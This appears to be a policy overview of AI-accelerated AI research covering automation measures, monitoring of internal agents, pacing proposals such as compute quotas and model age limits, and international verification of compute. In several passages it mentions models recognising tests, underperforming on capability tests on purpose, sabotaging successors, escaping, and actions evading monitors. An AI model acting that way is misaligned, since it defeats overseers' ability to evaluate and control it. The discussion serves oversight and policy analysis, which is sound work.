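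Whether a trigger has been reached depends heavily on how automation is defined. In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues suggested using the point at which AI carries out more than half of AI research. Anthropic passed this threshold long ago if collaboration counts. If AI has to lead the research, the company was about halfway to the threshold in August, and if AI has to work alone, it had made no progress toward it.

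Choosing what to investigate may be among the last parts of research that AI automates. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This is early evidence from a single company, but it reflects research judgement more directly than the share of code Claude writes.

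Anthropic also published figures on its oversight of the roughly 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor screened every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of those. People now do little of the checking, and these figures can't measure how many bad actions got past both systems.

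In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the compute used for research that AI carried out. The company calls these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capabilities equally, it counted that work as capabilities work. If AI accelerates both safety and capabilities research, regular figures like these would help show whether safety is keeping up.

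OpenAI released its own figures in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Its agents complete 46% of short research tasks on their own, according to iXBT. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, which also covers longer work, because short tasks are the easiest to automate. Until companies use the same definitions, each company's figures are mainly useful for tracking its own progress. OpenAI has also promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and began by disclosing six cases.

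### How fast is progress itself?

Automation matters for a takeoff because it may speed up AI progress, so a trigger could be based on the pace of progress itself. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, based partly on an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the company's models had gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

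The result is sensitive to the assumed start date of the acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two of Anthropic's earlier calculations. If the acceleration began with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with the next version, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger figure depends heavily on one unusually good model released two months later.

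Progress can also speed up for other reasons. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its version of the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. At the time, companies were starting to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and AI was doing little of their research. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

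Staff surveys don't settle how far AI research has been automated. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size.

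Even a correct figure for individual productivity would be hard to convert into a company's rate of progress, because researchers still have to wait for compute and experiments. Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this to mean that people would have to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that five times would be enough. If a survey correctly found that employees were working 12 times as fast, the company would be far short of doubling its progress if the threshold is 40, but well past it if the threshold is five.

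### What the law requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires each large developer to describe how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's emergency services office every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the law doesn't specify which indicators to measure, so a company could comply without reporting the share of research that AI performs or how fast the research is progressing.

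New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The deadline is useful when something goes wrong, but AI research that speeds up smoothly produces no incident to report.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties apply only once a company places a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before then. A developer that keeps its best model in-house to do research may therefore have to tell EU regulators little about it, although the Act requires some disclosure of training compute for models it covers.

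Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either cover internal research inadequately or don't specify indicators. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports, and independent evaluation before a company uses a new model internally. Such evaluation would close the gap left by rules that apply only at release. Reports would also have to become more frequent as research sped up. At ten times today's pace, the three months between California summaries would contain two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

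### Evaluators inside the companies

Voluntary agreements have moved faster than the law. In METR's assessment of Anthropic from August to October, researchers saw compute data, staff surveys and scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so the public version lacks most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

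Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. The danger is real, but the argument is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. Legislators could test the argument by reading the full report in confidence, and thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

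Separately, some evaluators now have continuing access to AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

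When a measurement is meant to trigger action, delays are a bigger problem than redactions. Officials don't need to know which algorithm caused an acceleration if an evaluator they trust can announce that a company has crossed a threshold. But an announcement two months late may be useless.

Bank examiners also work for a public authority that can compel a bank to cooperate and can act on what they find. METR has no such power. It takes no payment from AI companies, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes, but it depends on them for access. Because METR works at both companies, it can compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect both assessments.

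### Can a trigger fixed in advance work?

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is AI research automation that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In August the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which also saw a private version of the report, found that the public version understated the acceleration. In November METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

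In METR's data, the acceleration begins in October 2025, about a year before the public got a clear account of it. The delay in recognising the threshold itself was probably shorter, because AI's contribution grew during that year and Anthropic may not have crossed it until the summer or autumn. But even people with a number written down in advance and access to the company's data disagreed about whether it had been reached. Chan and colleagues calculate that 17 months would pass between full automation and a tenfold pace, and a year's delay would use up most of that time.

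Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which was already fast by Epoch's measure. If Anthropic had followed the industry's earlier trend, two successive 1.9-fold accelerations would make its progress about 3.6 times as fast as in the two years before April 2024. A trigger based only on speed might then have gone off before AI was doing much research. A trigger that counts only the acceleration due to AI would avoid this false alarm, but it requires estimating how much of the acceleration AI caused, and even METR's researchers are very uncertain about that.

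A threshold for the share of research that is automated could also miss a large increase in the potential speed-up. The tasks left to people limit how fast the whole process can go, so raising the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. A trigger set near full automation would have to detect small changes in a share that nobody can measure precisely.

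Companies could also game these measurements. At present, a company that reports a high level of automation may impress investors and customers, and nothing forces it to slow down. If reporting a high level could stop a training run, the company would have a reason to understate it. It could call work collaborative when AI had led it, or have employees approve results they hadn't read. Compute bills and payrolls are harder to falsify because auditors already check them, though a company could still mislead evaluators about what it used the compute for. Evaluators with access to the raw records could catch some of this.

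These problems make a single number a poor basis for an automatic shutdown. They are less serious if crossing a low threshold triggers a measure that does little harm in a false alarm, such as weekly reports to a regulator or a larger team of evaluators. For more burdensome measures, several indicators could trigger a compulsory decision within two weeks on whether to impose them. Governments could also put the burden of proof on the company, so that a restriction would begin on a set date unless evaluators confirmed that automation was still below the threshold. The restriction would then take effect if data were missing, which would give companies a reason to let evaluators see more.

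## Slowing AI companies within one country

Evidence that AI research is speeding up is useful only if somebody can act on it, and the most direct response is to slow the research down. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

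In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow down together. They asked for a way to slow down to be prepared in advance. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether or when a slowdown would be needed, but he signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. The full text of the letter is in thezvi's commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

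The request was modest, which made it easy to support. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. According to a count cited by thezvi, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatures therefore show that many senior people are worried about the speed of progress, but they don't show what a typical employee thinks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence to be disastrous, found the statement too mild. He objected that asking for time to develop "security measures" makes the problem sound like one that ordinary precautions could solve.

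### What the US government could do now

A week later the AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, argued that the US government could make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation", though preparation would make the slowdown less burdensome and more effective. But Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn that their preferred kind of pacing will be impossible unless preparation starts now.

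These claims are compatible because they concern different policies. The AI Futures Project means that the government could order a simple halt. Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for IFP, want officials to define when automated research becomes dangerous, and then to push companies that pass that point towards safer work or towards spreading the AI they already have. Officials can order a halt without knowing much about what a company is doing, but they need to see its research to redirect it.

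The AI Futures Project describes four options.

| Option | Example of the rule | Needed beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute must serve outside customers | Very little, if penalties are harsh and whistleblowers have protection | Companies can stockpile training data, and people can keep making models cheaper to run |
| Compute quotas | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors who can check how companies use compute, and tests of unreleased models | Safety research can also improve capabilities |
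| Minimum age for AI researchers | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may do AI research | Auditors who can recognise AI research from a model's activity | Many tasks are borderline |
| Cap on assessed risk | At most a 1% risk of AI takeover per company per month | Several competent risk assessors with wide access to each company | The estimates are subjective, and companies will lobby the assessors |

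The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce quotas or an age limit. Under the example quotas, a company would have 5% of its compute left for capabilities research. The group's model assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Chan and colleagues estimate that even 5% of OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of a million expert researchers, although the company would also need some of it for experiments and training.

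A company could evade the customer quota by selling computing time to an outside firm and buying the training data that firm generates. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. A company could also evade the safety quota by labeling capabilities research as safety research, and many projects are both. To discourage this, the group would make companies publish the code and results of research done under the safety quota. A company that used the quota for capabilities research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

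Full publication might lead companies to avoid testing safety methods on their best models, because the code would reveal how those models work. The group suggests letting auditors approve redactions. It also suggests starting with a quota of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities. The government could raise the quota to 25% once the arrangement worked. That would be a large change, since safety work received only about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in July.

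In an intelligence explosion, each new model helps to build the next one almost immediately. The age limit slows this feedback loop by making companies wait nine months before using a model for research, however quickly they built it. The rule would have little effect if AI contributed little to research, so people who doubt that an explosion is coming have less reason to oppose it. In the group's modelling, the age limit allows faster progress than the quotas at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. The public would also get each model before the company used it for research, so outsiders would have nine months to notice a problem with the model before it could try to sabotage its successors.

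Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. A model that fixes a bug in training software is probably doing some, while one that fixes the payroll system probably isn't. Much of the work in between would be hard to classify, and auditors would have to classify it as fast as AI agents do it.

To prepare, the AI Futures Project recommends trying all the options, beginning with a safety quota of 5 to 20%. Companies and officials could also vet auditors in advance and agree on what information the auditors may see. A trial would reveal loopholes while mistakes would still do little harm.

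### What a 1% monthly risk adds up to

The cap on risk is the most ambitious option, because it would restrict companies only as far as safety required. A company with strong evidence that its work was safe could move faster. Companies would also have a reason, which a quota wouldn't give them, to use AI designs that were ten times less efficient but easier to oversee.

The AI Futures Project illustrates the cap with three companies, each allowed a 1% risk per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Each company then has a 99% chance of getting through a month without one. Over 17 months, three companies accumulate 51 company-months, so the chance that none of them causes a takeover is

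0.99^51 ≈ 0.60

That leaves a 40% chance of takeover. The group's example for a full-speed takeoff lasting 18 months is 75%. Across three companies, that works out to about 2.5% per company per month, so companies would have to cut their monthly risk by more than half to meet the cap.

The calculation treats the companies' risks as independent and the same every month, though the group expects the later months to be more dangerous. A bigger problem is that 17 months is about as long as the group's full-speed takeoff, and slowing down would lengthen it. If the takeoff lasted 30 months at the same monthly risk, the chance of avoiding a takeover would fall to about 40%. To keep that chance at 60%, the government would have to lower the cap to about 0.6%. A slower takeoff is safer only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the number of months rises.

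Even a 1% monthly risk is very high by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over every hour of the month, a 1% risk is nearly 14,000 times that limit, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash.

It is also doubtful that anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates of risk. In August, the group thought a risk cap was probably the ideal system if a government could run it well. By December, it had concluded that a cap was the wrong way to pace AI for now, and it preferred limits on the compute that companies use for AI research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That seems right while risk assessment is so immature, because an auditor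 can show that a company used 12% of its compute on an activity limited to 5%, but can't prove that a risk was 3%.

### Anthropic's six weeks

The clearest voluntary slowdown so far is Anthropic's, announced on 30 November 2026. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety, as La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

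Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's group estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because the rest of the research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers and AI agents can still run experiments, find better algorithms and improve existing models. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned, so the new model may be better than the one the company would have started in November. This recovers most of the lost time. The same reasoning implies that Anthropic loses little of its research lead, even if it loses some sales by releasing a product later. The delay is valuable mainly because it gives the security and alignment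 teams more time, a benefit that a forecast of capabilities doesn't measure.

Anthropic's other new rule would have more effect if it lasted. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend the period considerably. He aims to prevent AI from building its own successors without people understanding or taking part in the work.

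Lifland's group modelled both periods. Keeping up a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks at the median, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The second is delayed more because companies must wait again with each new model. This forecast assumes the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Congress is very unlikely to act that quickly, and companies would probably argue that many improvements were too small to count.

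Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. In August, his group proposed the same kind of rule with a wait of nine months instead of two to three.

Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Regulators could block the training or use of models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This power to block models has the same weakness as the risk cap, because somebody must judge whether the improvements are sufficient.

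### Limits based on predicting text

Capability thresholds like those Amodei proposes need a metric, so that companies and regulators can agree when a model has crossed a threshold. A simple candidate is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, an evaluator has the model read a passage one token at a time and give a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

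perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. The measure would appeal to a regulator because different companies could run the same test on the same hidden text and get one number each, and nobody would have to judge the quality of an answer.

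But companies now develop many skills through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much better at research without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity could therefore push companies to use more reinforcement learning.

Such a limit could change how companies build dangerous systems without reducing the number they build. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many capability tests, some of them secret. A company could cheat by training its model to do badly on the tests, but auditors might detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped. They could also have AI systems search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

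### When a delay buys the most safety

A country that can delay AI development for only a limited time has to choose when to do so. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to timing risky surgery for a fatal disease. Waiting may make the operation safer, but the patient can die in the meantime. He considers only people alive today and assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, raising their average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%.

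The more useful question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a constant rate r. People die at a rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With Bostrom's values of 1/40 for m₀ and 1/1,400 for m₁, suppose the initial risk is 50%. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by 20% a year, the best wait is about 7.3 years, by which time the risk is down to 10%. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. If it cuts the risk by 2% a year, the model recommends launching at once, with even odds of killing everyone, because waiting achieves so little.

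Few people would accept that last recommendation, and it depends heavily on counting only people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and acknowledges that very long delays can be best if they are counted. The model also overstates the harm of a short delay. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year.

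Bostrom's argument about timing is more persuasive. Safety researchers have to guess what a dangerous system will be like until it exists, when they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months after that, then fast progress for about another year, before the easier problems run out. He summarises his policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then deploy it slowly. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years and comes when the system is ready but not yet in wide use.

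Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system carries a 40% risk and a country can delay for at most six months. If safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year before the system exists, using the delay then lowers the risk to 38%. If the same research halves the risk in the first six months after the system exists, using the delay then lowers it to 20%.

The AI Futures Project agrees that time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when more capable AI can help with safety. It criticises fixed quotas partly because they provide most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Cotton-Barratt thinks the need for safety spending peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence, which also favours saving the delay for later.

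Saving it has risks, though. Bostrom assumes that the rapid safety progress will happen, but nobody has observed it at this level of capability. In his models, a company can also keep a finished system under control while studying it, but a real system might be stolen or escape. Tests may also reveal less than expected. In one version of the model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe has an 80% chance of passing each test, so it would pass three in a row about half the time. Models can also recognise real tests. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety researchers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

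Officials might also act too late. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin no later than when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. But by the time everyone agrees that companies have reached this point, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. Bostrom warns, however, that if people slow down too soon and nothing happens, they may be less willing to do so again. A small trial is therefore more attractive than a long early pause, because officials would learn how to slow companies down without using up much of the lead or much public patience.

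In several scenarios, Bostrom even recommends hurrying to the stage where safety research is fastest. He doesn't account for the time other preparations take. Hurrying would leave less time to build secure data centres and pass laws, and the late pause would depend on some of that work.

### Would rivals overtake?

Competition between companies is the easiest objection to answer with a law. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company would benefit from a general slowdown but lose if it slowed down alone. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as Rodriguez notes. A law that binds every American company removes this reason for racing, but it does not remove the fear of China.

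The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because there would be no new American models and methods to copy. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limiting American companies' compute or automated research would use up part of their lead, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect.

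Holding finished models back from the public would probably reduce the American lead even less. If copying American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay each release by six months, the Chinese companies lose about as much time as copying would have saved them. But delaying releases wouldn't slow an intelligence explosion, because the American companies could keep using the unreleased models for research.

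Slowing down might even preserve more of the American lead. As long as American companies can't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing their weights, a race to superhuman AI could hand it to China almost immediately. Slowing down would give them time to improve security first. That argument works only if companies use the time that way, and much of the necessary construction takes years.

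Domestic pacing can therefore gain a year or so, and people disagree about whether that is enough. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes Amodei, who wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, which only an agreement with China could provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. If Amodei is right, a national law could provide most of the time needed, whereas on Lifland's view its main purpose is to gain time for an international agreement, which would also need ways to check foreign compliance.

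### What a slowdown would cost

Slowing AI also delays its benefits, such as new cures and abundant robotic labour (Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). If superintelligence could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to about 62 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. By this count, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, even without counting future generations.

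This exaggerates the harm of delay, because new treatments would still need trials, factories and clinics. It also assumes that an AI takeover would kill everyone, which it might not. But supporters of a slowdown still have to show that it would reduce the risk enough to outweigh the harm. A delay during which companies did little extra safety work could easily fail to do that.

Supporters also reply that people could keep using existing AI. Rodriguez points out that businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit today's models. The example quotas might make those models cheaper, since companies would have to sell at least 70% of their compute to customers. This reply addresses worries about jobs and ordinary products better than it addresses the needs of patients whose diseases only a much more capable AI could cure.

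Ending a slowdown could also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Under the example quotas, a company could raise the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 5% back to 50% overnight. The AI Futures Project considers this less serious in a domestic slowdown, which would be short, than under a long international agreement. Lifting the limits in steps would reduce the danger, unless the government had ended them because China was about to take the lead.

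### Governments that abuse the power, and promises nobody can check

A government that can slow AI companies can use that power against companies it dislikes. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where the public would see less of it. Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore want to avoid creating any regulatory body that is easy to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. They also want policies that don't disadvantage more cautious companies.

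The AI Futures Project argues that compute quotas are relatively safe in this respect because every company faces the same percentages and auditors can measure violations that an official ignores, whereas a risk assessor who favours one company can always call it a matter of judgement. But equal quotas don't affect companies equally. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily use 70% of its machines to serve customers, while a new competitor might have to leave many of its machines idle. A government could choose percentages with that in mind.

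Voluntary slowdowns avoid this danger, but outsiders can't easily check them. Tech Trenches raises this problem with Anthropic's 14-day rule, which exempts safety work but lets the company decide what counts as safety work. Evaluators with employee-like access could check much of this. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that outside monitoring has little force without government penalties, and that AI companies cannot be relied on to restrain their own industry. thezvi doubts that even compulsory risk reports would achieve much if a company wanted to game them.

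OpenAI's record supports the sceptics. Rodriguez reports that the company took a costly precaution, pausing its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. But when the testers later said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, OpenAI released it anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions".

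The US government has shown little interest in requiring a slowdown. TechRadar reported that President Trump rejected one in September, saying it would let China catch up. On September 29, he and the leaders of six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

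The accord contains some of what pacing would need. Outside evaluators who already know a company's systems could later check its use of compute, and the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But none of its four promises limits how fast a company may advance. The AI Futures Project thinks some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, as might an agency with the power to compel audits. Officials could revise a 70% quota in an afternoon, but they may have to wait for Congress to pass a law before they can impose one.

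## Verifying an international slowdown

A US law might slow American AI companies for about a year before Chinese companies caught up. A longer slowdown would need China to slow down too, and neither government would take the other's word that it had. Both might prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would rather race than be the only one to slow down, so both will keep going if neither can see what the other is doing.

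Rival states have escaped this trap before by finding ways to check on each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) cites the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, an agreement that new verification methods helped make possible.

Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a more dangerous one. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods, but research on verifying AI rules began only in 2020, a month before OpenAI released GPT-3, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. If two leaders agreed in a crisis to stop AI development, they would still have to build a way to verify that both had stopped. Until it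 worked, each would have a reason to keep a secret project running in case the other did.

### Counting and locating the chips

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a drive, but a frontier model needs thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies design and a few factories make. Inspectors at those factories could record every new chip and its destination. To find the chips already sold, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, satellite images and intelligence reports.

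*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would give each country 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would have to move these clusters into declared data centres and list the location, type and number of the chips. It would also have to update the list every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

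Nobody has tried to meet such a deadline. A government that had already traced its country's chips might manage it, but one that started on the day of the treaty could easily miss it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, want international tracking to begin soon because it will get harder. They cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, each year adds more than twice the computing power that existed at its start. Scher and colleagues add that large secret government data centres probably didn't exist in 2025, but governments may build some as they recognise what superintelligence would mean for their security.

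Counting chips does not commit anyone to a slowdown, so it is a natural option to prepare in advance. It also has the clearest deadline, because a chip that leaves the factory unrecorded may be very hard to find later.

### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways a country could cheat. It could lie about what a declared data centre did, truthfully report forbidden work and hope that nobody notices, run unreported work in a declared data centre, or build a hidden one.

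Inspectors have to guard against all four ways of cheating, because a cheat will choose the one least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 95% of false reports but only 30% of hidden data centres, they have about a 30% chance of catching a careful cheat, and better checks on reports won't raise that chance.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could, in principle, guard against all four kinds of cheating, so using several would provide backups.

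| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a signed record of their work | Some features exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record signs of activity, such as power use | Methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete |
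| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the other side | Already operating |

Features built into the chip would show inspectors the most, because the chip would certify which code and data produced a model. But the inspecting country would have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed or modified. Such features also have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion at 2023 prices.

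Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips and keep them simple enough for both sides to examine. In one method, a country declares a training run and hands over its code, data and intermediate results. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on their own chips and check whether the results nearly match. They then compare the computing that the declared work needed with the total that power meters suggest took place. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of that total, the country has to explain the rest.

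This method is imprecise enough that a small secret project could hide within the margin of error. A country might also invent plausible records for a training run that never happened, and researchers don't yet have complete tests for such fakes. Precise monitoring could require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip.

### Inspections that keep secrets

A country could prove a great deal about its compliance by handing over its models and code, but its rival would then have them. Harack and colleagues propose a way to avoid this. Hardware in the inspected data centre calculates a short string of characters from the code and data it is using. The string reveals nothing about them, but any change to them would produce a different string. The country later takes the code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there recalculate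 the string, check that it matches the original to prove that nothing has been swapped, and run the agreed tests. Only the test results leave the neutral data centre, for example that a model passed.

Some of the technology exists. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used security features in existing chips to run confidential tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The participants in that pilot were cooperative, whereas the technology used to verify a treaty would have to withstand the best hackers of two hostile governments. The neutral data centre doesn't exist yet, and Harack and colleagues list a roadmap for building one as future research. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that tools of this kind could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

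### Finding hidden data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs builders, specialised equipment and a lot of electricity. Satellites can detect unusual construction or heat, but a government might build underground, disguise the data centre as an ordinary factory, or spread the work over many small sites.

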